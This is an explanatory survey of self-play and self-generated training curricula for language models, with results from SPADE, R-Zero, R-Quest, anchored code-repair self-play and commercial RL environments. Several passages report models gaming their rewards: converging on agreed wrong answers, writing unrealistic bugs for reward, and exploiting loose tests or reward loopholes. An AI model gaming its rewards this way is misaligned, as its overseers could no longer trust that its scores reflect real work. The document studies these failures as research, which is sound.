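An agent that always uses the shortcut wins every time, with or without the hint, so the designer gets no reward. The paper doesn't give actual results for the car game, but it gives average scores for two other games, the audio task and the fiber task. The rewards in this table are approximate because they treat the average score without the hint as the agent's win rate, although a game can also give partial credit.

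| Game | Score without hint | Score with hint | Difficulty score | Hint score | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dispute, if the agent always uses the shortcut | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio task | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Fiber task | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

For the audio task, 0.30 is 0.10 below the target band, so the difficulty score is 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.6. The regret of 0.35 is above 0.15, so the hint score is 1. The reward is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76.

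The hint helped far more in the fiber task, but that task gets a lower reward because the agent never won it without the hint. Any regret of 0.15 or more receives the full hint score, so this part of the reward mostly separates games where a hint helps from games where it doesn't.

The designer improved during training. The share of games that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% to 31%, even though the agent had become much stronger. By this measure, more than two-thirds of the games were still too easy or too hard at the end. The share of physics games that gave away the governing formula in their opening message also fell, from 25% to 5%.

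A late example puts the agent in a laboratory, where it heats, expands and cools a gas and must calculate the overall change in entropy. The environment's replies list the actions available next, so the agent can complete the opening stages without knowing any thermodynamics.

### Scores on eight benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested their largest model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on eight benchmarks kept out of training. Four are sets of puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. The others are two mathematics competitions, a set of difficult science questions and a coding test. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on RLVE, a set of 400 environments engineered by hand, and on a fixed set of environments that the model had written before training began.

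| Training | Four puzzle sets | Mathematics, science and coding | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 62.2 | 50.2 |
| Fixed set written by the same model | 40.4 | 62.4 | 51.4 |
| RLVE | 46.3 | 59.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 51.5 | 65.1 | 58.3 |

Most of SPADE's improvement came from the puzzles, the tests most like the games it trained on. The average gain was 13.2 points on the puzzles and 2.9 on the other benchmarks. However, SPADE led RLVE by about five points in both groups. Its lead was as large on the other benchmarks because training on RLVE had made the model slightly worse at mathematics, science and coding.

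The lead was much smaller, less than two points, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At both sizes, RLVE produced better results in the mathematics competitions. Self-written environments may become more useful as models improve, but three model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In a second set of experiments, the designer wrote simulated services, such as banks and support desks, where the agent had to use software tools to carry out a user's instructions. The large model's score on one benchmark, ACEBench-Agent, rose from 62.0 to 75.9. This is weaker evidence for self-play because the researchers did not train the same model on a fixed set of tool environments for comparison. They also instructed the designer to write tasks of the same general type as those in the benchmarks, though they did not show it any benchmark questions.

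Some of the generated success tests were loose. In a support-desk environment from late in training, the agent's first instruction is to find all new tickets marked high priority. The test checks that two such tickets exist, which doesn't show that the agent looked for them.

### Which parts of SPADE mattered?

The researchers also trained versions of the 30-billion-parameter model with parts of the system removed or replaced.

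| Version | Average on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| A different reward for the designer | 55.9 |
| Two skill categories instead of six | 53.7 |
| No document collection | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| No training at all | 50.2 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

The reported results for each version come from the point in training where it had the best average on these same benchmarks. This probably makes all the trained versions, including the full system, look slightly better than they are.

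The documents had the clearest effect. Without them, the designer at one stage wrote the same game about a rotating maze 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues measured variety in a way that discounts near-duplicates. By that measure, 100 games from the full system were equivalent to about 68 completely different ones, while 100 games from the version without documents were equivalent to four. The memory shows the designer which earlier games were useful, so that it can write variations on them. Removing it did not reduce variety but lowered performance by about five points.

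The effect of training the designer is harder to isolate. The version that scored 40.5 lacked both designer training and memory, so comparing it with the full system doesn't separate their effects. It is better to compare it with the version that lacked only memory, which had a trained designer and scored 12.7 points higher.

The score of 40.5 also needs care because it is strangely low. The same model, before any training, wrote the fixed set of environments that led to a score of 51.4, so the designer's lack of training alone can't explain why the score fell so far below the original model's. Training the model only as an agent may have damaged its ability to design environments, since both roles share the same weights, but the experiments don't test this.

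The comparison with GPT-5.5 changes even more variables at once. GPT-5.5 was the stronger model, but it wrote all its environments in advance, without a memory or any information about the agent's progress, so the full system's five-point lead doesn't show that a trained 30-billion-parameter model designs better environments than GPT-5.5. Testing that would require letting GPT-5.5 keep writing new environments during training, with access to the same memory.

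It is also uncertain how much the hint contributes. The alternative reward in the table favours games on which the agent's score is far from its recent average for that skill. It uses neither a hint nor the 40–60% target band, so the difference of 2.4 points could come from either. No version kept the band and removed only the hint. For the two smaller models, the measured regret was below zero for long stretches, so the hint score was zero, yet both models improved by more than five points. The target band may therefore account for much of the improvement.

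### Choices that people made for SPADE

Using two skill categories instead of six, with no other changes, reduced SPADE's 8.1-point gain by 4.6 points. People had written the list of six: mathematical reasoning, logical deduction, spatial reasoning, pattern recognition, optimization and causal inference. Slightly more than half of the gain in this experiment therefore depended on a human contribution that takes very little work.

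People also chose the document collection, which supplied most of the variety, and wrote long instructions for the designer model. The instructions require hidden information, several moves and partial credit for progress, and they list common mistakes to avoid. For tool use, they include a complete sample environment, and each request specifies one of ten subject areas and one of four task types. The researchers had evidently seen generated environments go wrong in many ways, and their warnings gave the model knowledge about task design that it did not have to discover itself.

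Humans also chose the validity checks, the target win rate and the learning algorithm, GRPO. In the main run, the model invented 3,310 games, wrote the rules and reward for each, and adjusted the difficulty as the agent improved. It therefore did most of the first two jobs of a human task designer and part of the third, but people still did the fourth, because they chose the final tests.

### Exploring before setting a task

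A proposer can also set tasks in an environment that people have already built. The difficulty is determining which tasks are possible there. For example, a model that has seen only the opening screen of a messaging app may propose sending a message to a contact who doesn't exist.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer explore the environment before it chooses a task and carries it out. The system saves the final state, and the solver succeeds if it reaches a matching one. This provides a verifier without anyone having to write one, and it shows that the task is possible.

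The proposer also saves intermediate states, which are used to give the solver partial credit. If a task has four saved steps and the solver completes three before failing, it scores 0.75. This matters when tasks are long. If the solver succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail about two-thirds of the time. The solver would then learn nothing from the task under GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, but with partial credit it can still learn from the attempts that got further.

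The researchers tested Explorer-Zero on AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps whose creators spent five months producing the data. A model with 30 billion parameters completed 59.67% of the test tasks after training on tasks it had set itself, and 62.65% after training on the human-written ones. The self-set tasks were therefore nearly as effective, without the five months of work. On AppWorld and two other benchmarks, models that practised on their own tasks before moving on to human-written ones did better than models that trained only on the human-written ones.

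## Why do self-generated curricula stall, drift or collapse?

*R-Zero* (2025) reports that the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose by 6.49 points over three rounds of training. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds. The score peaked at 49.1 in round three and then fell to 34.6, below the 46.2 the model scored before training.

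Performance can *collapse* because training starts to reward wrong answers. It can *stall* because the proposer keeps setting the same few problems. The solver can also *drift*, getting better at its own tasks but worse at the ones people care about. All three can happen in a single run, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

### Collapse: when wrong answers agree

Most attempts to prevent collapse adjust the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared the reward with a *data gate*, a filter that decides which of the proposer's tasks enter the training data. The experiment used Absolute Zero's deduction puzzle, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. One 4-billion-parameter model was both proposer and solver. The gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the gate off,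 any readable puzzle entered the training data.

The solver received one of two rewards:

Correctness reward = 1 if the answer matches Python's output, otherwise 0

Agreement reward = the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer

The proposer earned more for puzzles that the solver got wrong. In some runs, an answer was marked wrong if it differed from Python's output, and in others if it differed from the proposer's own prediction of that output. The experiments covered seven combinations, all repeated in a toy programming language.

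| Proposer relies on | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python or toy interpreter | Correctness | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python or toy interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own prediction | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python or toy interpreter | Correctness | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own prediction | Correctness | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
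| Python or toy interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own prediction | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

On Python, every run with the gate learned and every run without it ended near zero, whatever the reward.

Suppose that six of the 16 attempts give the wrong answer 5, four give the correct answer 7, and the other six all differ. Under the agreement reward, each 5 earns about 0.38, each 7 earns 0.25 and each of the others earns about 0.06. GRPO strengthens answers that score above the group's average, so it strengthens 5 the most. More attempts then give 5, which raises its reward further. Once all 16 agree, every answer earns the full reward of 1, so GRPO has no differences to learn from and the model keeps answering 5. In the ungated runs with this reward, the gap between reward and accuracy reached almost 1.0, the largest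 possible, within about 200 training steps.

The runs that rewarded correctness failed for another reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on details such as how Python displays decimals, so the recorded "correct" answers gave the solver very little useful information.

The toy language separates these two causes. It has 15 operations on two whole numbers, and a program always produces the same single whole number. Without the gate, runs that rewarded agreement still collapsed, but runs that rewarded correctness stayed close to where they started. Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. The toy results qualify this, because the reward determined which runs collapsed once the language itself ruled out ambiguous puzzles. The gated runs' gains in the toy language are also modest, since chance could easily shift a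 score by 0.04 on a test of 150 problems.

Among the ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement, the one whose proposer could check Python's output collapsed sooner than the one whose proposer relied on its own predictions. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They suggest that a better-informed proposer writes cleaner programs, so a solver rewarded for agreement settles on an answer sooner, whether or not the answer is right. The evidence is thin, since both Python runs ended in nearly the same place. In the toy language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished higher (0.38 against 0.18). The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks.

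The researchers then let a fixed share of the failed programs through the gate, using the agreement reward. Accuracy was 0.674 with a strict gate, 0.651 when 20% of failed programs got in, and 0.004 at 40%. The problem appeared earlier in the training data, where the gap between reward and accuracy had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 when only 5% got in. It appeared much later in a broader average over several kinds of test, which was still slightly above its starting value at 40%.

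In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. The same leak did almost no harm when present from the start, so results may vary a lot between runs.

Encouraging the solver to keep trying different answers can help prevent collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that this can preserve more correct answers among the model's attempts, but does not show how to overturn a wrong majority or repair a model that has already collapsed.

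### R-Zero's filter

R-Zero also filters questions, keeping those on which roughly 30% to 80% of the solver's attempts agree, because these should be neither too easy nor too hard. The filter doesn't check whether a question makes sense, so a question with a missing condition can pass if it produces the same kind of disagreement.

Li, Huang and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check whether 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five questions that passed the filter, only 27.6% were valid, so the filter made the training data worse.

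To test whether invalid questions did harm, the researchers trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The model scored 46.5 after training on the set with invalid questions and 49.9 after training on the repaired set.

Their own system, R-Quest, adds two checks:

- **Validity.** The solver first learns to reply "INVALID" to a flawed question. If more than half of its attempts do so, the proposer loses reward and the question stays out of training.
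- **Novelty.** A frozen copy of the original model compares each question with eight others from the same batch. If any of them is the same exercise in different words, the proposer earns nothing.

R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9, in round ten. Performance collapsed late in the run without the validity check, but declined less and stayed above the starting point without the novelty check. By round ten, R-Zero's most common answer was correct for 2% of the valid questions it had generated, compared with 55% for R-Quest.

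R-Quest depends on outside help. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the examples used to train the solver to recognise flawed questions, and the solver kept training on some of them in every round. Like J-Zero, R-Quest did better when its judge kept learning. Its best score over five rounds was 51.6, compared with 49.9 when the judge of validity was fixed.

### Stalling: the same problem in different words

A strict gate that keeps out bad puzzles can still leave the model with too few new ones. In Pu and colleagues' gated runs, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored puzzles, and hardly at all after about 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the training data. The researchers recommend occasionally adding outside tasks instead of loosening the gate.

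In mathematics, repetition is easy to miss. Suppose one problem is to find how many chickens and how many rabbits are on a farm, given 35 animals with 94 legs, and another is to find how many motorcycles and how many cars are in a car park, given 35 vehicles with 94 wheels. Both lead to the same equations, x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, so the second gives a solver little new practice.

R-Zero penalizes questions that share many words with others in the same batch, to discourage repetition. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, point out that the penalty doesn't account for questions from earlier rounds and that it compares wording instead of the reasoning a solution requires. They had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and the share it labelled duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over R-Zero's run. The increase is more informative than the levels, which are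 probably too high because they instructed GPT-4o to count any two questions that used the same technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt.

Li, Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. In round five, three types of exercise made up 59.5% of their sample from R-Zero. R-Zero's word-matching procedure had split the most common type into 22 groups, so the penalty for repeating it was small.

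R-Diverse translates each question into a short program that would solve it, and compares the programs. It also keeps a memory of earlier questions and applies this penalty:

Penalty = ½ · max(0, closest similarity − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

The first term discourages copying one old question. The second discourages returning to a crowded area of earlier questions. Stored questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget old skills. These are R-Diverse's average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

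| Model size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 56.5 |

In the same experiments, R-Zero's score for the smaller model fell from 49.1 in round three to 42.9 in round five, which cancelled nearly all of its gain. For the larger model, it fell only to 53.1. Removing R-Diverse's memory penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing words lowered it by 2.1.

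*OCNR* has a similar aim but trains a detector to recognise problems like those the solver has already practised on. The detector uses the solver's internal representation of a problem, and the proposer loses reward for problems that are too familiar.

Li, Huang and colleagues compared these methods on the 4-billion-parameter model. The best scores over five rounds were 49.1 for R-Zero, 49.6 for OCNR, 49.8 for R-Diverse and 51.6 for R-Quest. R-Diverse led R-Zero by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.5 in its own paper. These scores come from each method's best round, so they don't show which methods keep improving longest.

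A much simpler approach is to ban words at random. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) blocked 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary, with a new random selection for each batch. The proposer can work around any one missing word, but it can't rely on a fixed template when the missing words keep changing. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary proposer got stuck between the first and second rounds, while common measures of variety in wording hardly changed.

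With 25% of the vocabulary blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 after five rounds, compared with 39.4 for the unmodified system. Results at 4 billion parameters were mixed. Blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, while blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. The proposer's own answers also became less reliable, as GPT-4.1-mini's checks of the larger model show:

| Share of the proposer's answers that were correct | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
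|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 81.4% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 38.0% |
| 25% blocked | 61.8% | 34.9% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 32.4% |

Some errors were basic. One question asked how much money John had left after spending 10 of his 50 dollars, and the proposer answered 50.

To separate variety from correctness, Dineen and colleagues took the round-five questions from each system, kept those whose answers a stronger model could confirm, and trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model scored 41.3 when trained on questions from the restricted vocabulary and 38.2 when trained on questions from the full one. So the restricted vocabulary's more varied questions seem to have been better training material once those with wrong answers were removed.

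A self-generated curriculum can stall even while rewards rise. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a nine-round experiment that used the same three puzzle types as Absolute Zero. Rewards rose gradually, but the estimated amount of learnable structure in the puzzles was unstable.

Self-play may also help less when models have already had extensive further training. *OpenSIR* (2025) found that existing methods raised the scores of instruction-following models by at most 0.87 points and lowered those of reasoning models by up to 1.93. Its own method, which rewards problems that involve new mathematical concepts, raised mathematics scores by 3.35 points on average.

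### Drift: bugs that nobody would write

A curriculum can be valid, varied and suitably difficult but still teach the wrong things. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, had a 7-billion-parameter model take turns breaking and repairing short Python programs. The bug writer's reward depended on four repair attempts:

r = 1 if one, two or three attempts succeed

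r = −0.2 if all or none succeed

r = −1 if the altered program doesn't run or still passes every test

Tests can show that a program is broken but not whether the bug is realistic, so the bug writer can earn full reward for strange edits that rarely occur in practice.

To check for this, the researchers collected four kinds of bug for the same 127 programming tasks. People wrote the first kind and made the second by editing a language model's faulty code. The other two kinds were mistakes that the language models Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b made when trying to solve the tasks. The table shows the percentage of bugs that each system repaired.

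| Training | Human bugs | Human-edited bugs | gpt-oss-20b bugs | Qwen-7B bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 25.8 |
| Repair only, with an untrained bug writer | 58.3 | 30.7 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 27.9 |
| Self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 12.6 | 8.7 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

In this table, self-play does better on human bugs than the untrained model, although the paper describes it as getting worse on them. Its performance on human bugs rose early in training and then fell, while it kept improving on bugs from its own bug writer. The researchers used separate validation tasks to choose which version of each model to report, so the reported self-play version probably comes from before most of the decline.

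The size of the decline is unclear. In another comparison in the paper, self-play scores only 31.7% on human bugs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With a different starting model, DeepSeek-Coder, the score fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, or by about one bug.

*Anchored self-play* adds a reference set of 900 realistic bugs from the same four sources. The bug writer earns extra reward when its edits resemble these bugs, and the repairer practises on some of them. Practising on the reference bugs alone raised the average by 0.4 points and the extra reward alone raised it by 1.8, but together they raised it by 7.0. As few as 50 reference bugs helped.

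Most of the improvement was on bugs made by language models. On bugs made by humans, anchoring added 1.3 points, or about two out of 127. The reference set and the test also drew on the same four sources. On DebugBench, a separate collection, anchored self-play repaired 60.3% of bugs and ordinary self-play 58.7%.

People still decide what counts as realistic, because they choose the reference set. When that set contained only human bugs, the system repaired 67.5% of human bugs but no more than 12% of those made by language models.

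### Why real repositories may help

Self-play SWE-RL also trained a model on bugs it had planted itself, yet the model improved at fixing real software issues. It planted the bugs in existing projects, and instructing it to undo past changes worked best. Undoing those changes brings back older code written by real programmers, which contains information about how software actually changes.

Restricting the bug writer isn't enough by itself. Choi and colleagues also tried limiting it to a list of automatic changes to a program's structure. This version repaired 59.8% of human bugs and only 3 to 4% of those made by language models, less than unrestricted self-play did. The history of a real project may help because, unlike a list of permitted edits, it shows which of the possible changes people make.

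The two studies differ too much to settle the matter. Wei and colleagues used a larger model and much longer tasks, and their benchmarks don't separate bugs by origin, so some drift could have gone unnoticed. Choi and colleagues did not test repairs across whole repositories.

### The "invisible leash"

Some researchers suspect a deeper limit, which is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. If a model finds the right solution once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.08% chance of including it, and GRPO will almost never have a success to learn from. The same applies to a proposer, which can't be rewarded for a kind of task it never writes. On this view, self-play makes a model more reliable within its existing range without extending it.

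*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, sampling many answers to each question. The trained models were more consistent, but the questions for which they no longer found a verified solution outnumbered those they newly solved. However, the study concerns reinforcement learning in general, not models that set their own tasks. A model that finds no solution in a limited number of samples might also still be able to produce one.

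The code-repair experiments, however, suggest that training does more than make existing solutions more likely. If that were all it did, the untrained model should catch up when both models get more attempts. Instead, the lead from anchored self-play grew from 10.3 points with one attempt per bug to 13.4 points with ten (57.2% against 43.8%). Ten attempts are few, though, and the untrained model might still catch up with hundreds.

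Since Python can express any computation, the limit on generated tasks must come from which tasks the model is likely to write. Those tasks can change during training, much as POET's walkers used skills learned on one terrain to help them cross the next.

New information can also come from outside the model. Running a program can reveal an answer that the model would have got wrong. Documents can supply subjects it would not have chosen, as they did for SPADE's designer. Python can check a puzzle but won't supply a new kind of puzzle, which may be why Pu and colleagues' strict gate prevented collapse but not stalling.

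Other agents are a third source, as in hide-and-seek. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems in which groups of models evaluate one another's work instead of their own. This should help most when the groups make different mistakes. The survey also notes that long conversations between language models tend to end in similar states whatever the topic.

Dineen and colleagues found that a larger proposer barely improved the solver's results. Their 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 38.8 with an 8-billion-parameter proposer and 38.3 with a proposer its own size. This suggests that a proposer's limited range may not be the main obstacle, since a larger proposer would then be expected to set better tasks.

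## Do AI companies still rely on people to design tasks?

Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside tasks when a self-generated curriculum stalls, and AI companies already buy such tasks on a large scale. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Barber and Denain cite that report in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them. They describe a growing market that is mostly hidden from the public.

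### Plans and spending

Known spending is much lower than $1 billion. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was paying suppliers of coding and computer-use environments tens of millions of dollars a year, and predicts three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Even if spending started at $90 million and grew fivefold, it would reach only $450 million. The figures may cover different things, since a laboratory's budget could also include its own staff and other kinds of environment. Wing invests in this market, so it benefits if others expect growth.

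The available figure for OpenAI covers all training data, not just environments. The company forecast spending $500 million on training data in 2026 and less after that, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion, so environments are a small part of the cost of building a model.

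### Who writes and checks the tasks?

The suppliers include new firms and older data-labelling companies. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) names Mechanize, a start-up that reportedly works with Anthropic and offers engineers up to $500,000 a year, and Surge, a labelling company with $1.2 billion in annual revenue. Bespoke Labs has raised $40 million over two funding rounds, one led by Wing (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026). The company builds simulated firms with code, support tickets, email and chat threads.

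Barber and Denain collected these typical prices:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| Computing used to train a model on one task (Mechanize's estimate) | $2,400 |

People with experience of the work write many of the tasks. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* announces a benchmark of 88 problems about investigating a company before buying it. Finance professionals wrote and reviewed every problem, using anonymised data from real deals. A mix of automatic verifiers scores the answers.

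Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to check tasks than to find experts. Supervisors have to make sure that contractors aren't getting a language model to write the tasks. They also have to look for shortcuts, such as a bug fix that the agent can copy from a later version of the same code. Buyers want tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. If the model never solves a task, a second person can check whether it is possible by trying it without seeing the answer.

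### RLVE's 400 environments

Reasoning problems can take a lot of human design work. For *RLVE*, researchers built all 400 environments by hand, many of them from programming competitions. The model has to work out each answer without running code, while the environment can run code to check it.

Many of the designs also make an answer much easier to check than to find. For an integration problem, the generator writes a random function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with that derivative, so it never has to solve an integral.

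The researchers also wrote a reward for each environment. For sorting a list of numbers, it is

r = (share of numbers in the right position)¹⁰

The model scores about 0.35 for a list with nine of ten numbers in the right place and about 0.001 for a list with five.

The only part that adapts is the difficulty. Each environment has numbered levels; in sorting, level 0 has about three numbers and level 20 about 20. RLVE adjusts the levels separately for each environment:

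1. Training starts at level 0.
2. The program draws each problem at random from the levels currently in use.
3. After enough attempts at the highest level, it checks the model's accuracy there. If this is at least 90%, it adds the next level.
4. It keeps at most four levels and drops the easiest.

RLVE's curriculum is cautious because, once four levels are in use, the model has already passed three of them. A teacher that maximised learnability would instead select problems the model solves half the time. However, RLVE's training algorithm discards problems on which every attempt earns the same reward. In tests on sorting and multiplication, the adaptive rule produced a larger share of usable problems than any of three fixed difficulty ranges. In a joint run on 256 environments, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12, so no single difficulty setting would have suited them all.

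The researchers also trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better with more environments. Since one environment can generate unlimited problems, the improvement must have come from greater variety.

RLVE also helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points after about 1,100 GPU hours. Further training on the original problems added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours.

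In 2025, the researchers tried to get language models to design the environments, but found it difficult to ensure clear questions, reliable generators and verifiers that could handle unexpected answers. The models also struggled to invent problems that were hard to solve but easy to check. SPADE's self-written environments have since produced better results than RLVE's on a larger model.

### Environments for about $4

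Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, automated much more of the design. Their system starts from a theme and writes a description of the rules, goals and rewards. Coding agents turn this into a program, run it and repair any errors. The environment then has to pass three checks:

- **Execution.** A simple agent plays for a short time, and the system removes any environment that crashes or hangs.
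- **Level generation.** The environment has to produce valid levels, for example ones with a reachable goal.
- **Reliability.** A weaker and a stronger language model both play. If the weaker one consistently scores higher, the system discards the environment because its rewards are probably close to random.

The last check can miss a flawed reward. If the stronger model is better at finding a loophole, the environment will pass.

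Of 100 themes, 65 led to environments that passed every check. The success rate was 60% for the 75 themes that a language model wrote alone and 80% for the 25 that people reviewed and edited. With so few reviewed themes, chance could explain part of the difference, but reading a short description is an easy way for people to help.

The average cost was $4.12 per environment. This appears to include the failures, in which case each environment that passed cost about $6.30. These are small text games, so the price isn't comparable with $300,000 for a replica of Slack. The researchers selected 36 of the 65 and used them mainly to test agents, so the experiments don't show how well the environments would work for reinforcement learning.

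### Synthetic tools and terminals

Other pipelines make environments where agents learn to use software. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on live services is risky because their conditions can't be reproduced and mistakes can have serious consequences.

*Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. Each environment consists of code and a database that agents access through standard tools. Training on only ten environments made the agent much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. This matches RLVE's finding that the number of different environments matters, although here a program generated them.

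In *Agent-World* (2026), one language model finds material for environments and writes the tasks, code and scoring guides. It also identifies an agent's weaknesses from its failed attempts, which automates part of the decision about what to practise next. The final tests are existing benchmarks.

Generating environments still involves a lot of waste. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared several methods, running each until it had produced 100 verified environments for training a language-model agent. Each method created between 194 and 210 task folders and used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is fewer than 30,000 tokens per verified environment, so the waste is acceptable if the verification is reliable.

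### Research problems by the billion

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a system that procedurally generates AI research tasks. In each task, a research agent has to invent part of a machine-learning algorithm. One task is to design a new loss function and network for a reinforcement learning agent. The research agent can experiment on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and DiscoGen then tests the resulting algorithm on two other environments.

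DiscoGen creates the test only after the research agent has finished, so the agent can't tailor its algorithm to the test. DiscoGen also restores any files the agent was not supposed to change.

The number of tasks in one research area is

N = 6b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

Here m is the number of algorithm parts, d the number of datasets and b the number of alternative versions of the underlying code. The 6 is three ways of judging the result multiplied by two starting points, a working baseline or an empty file. Each part is either fixed or open to change, and at least one must be open. Each dataset is used for development, used for testing or left out, with at least one for development and one for testing.

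With one version of the code, six parts and four datasets, there are 18,900 tasks, and with ten datasets there are about 21.5 million. The formula gives billions of tasks across all areas, but many differ only in which familiar dataset is used as the test.

Goldie and colleagues used DiscoGen to improve a research agent's instructions. Instructions developed on more tasks worked better, including in research areas not used to develop them. People had supplied DiscoGen's research areas, algorithm parts, datasets and performance measures, and the paper credits ten of its authors as task contributors.

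| System | World | Goal and reward | Range and order of tasks | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVE | People | People | People choose the environments; a program adjusts the difficulty | People |
| AutoEnv | Language model | Language model | Language model writes most themes; people edit some | Generated environments, selected by people |
| Agent World Model, Agent-World | Language model | Language model | Mostly the language model | Existing benchmarks |
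| DiscoGen | People | People | A program combines the parts | A separate set of tasks designed by hand |

### From generating tasks to automating AI research

Some open-endedness researchers now want to automate all of AI development. Tim Rocktäschel, who helped develop PLR, and Jeff Clune co-founded the company Recursive. Sakana AI has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Its stated aim is for agents to write, test and verify the code of the models they run on, using much less computing power than the largest companies have.

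Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine, developed with the University of British Columbia, keeps a growing family of coding agents that rewrite their own programs. Sakana AI reports that this raised their score on SWE-bench by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it. The system changed the agents' code, but it still measured progress on a benchmark made from real software problems.

DiscoPOP is closer to the laboratory's aim because a language model discovered it and it is a method for training language models. Digital Red Queen is closer to task generation. Its language models write programs that fight each other in a game called Core War, so each new opponent is a new problem, as in hide-and-seek. These are useful components, but none of them designs and trains its own successor.

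### Why do companies keep paying people?

One explanation is that generated environments are still not good enough. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many website replicas are useless because developers had a language model write them and left them full of bugs. The RLVE team's difficulties also support this explanation, though both accounts may be out of date.

Another possibility is that people now write a small amount of material for programs to multiply. In *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms*, the data company iMerit offers tasks written by experts, along with controlled variants of them. DiscoGen does the same on a far larger scale. If this is what companies are paying for, they can spend heavily on people even when much of the task design is automated.

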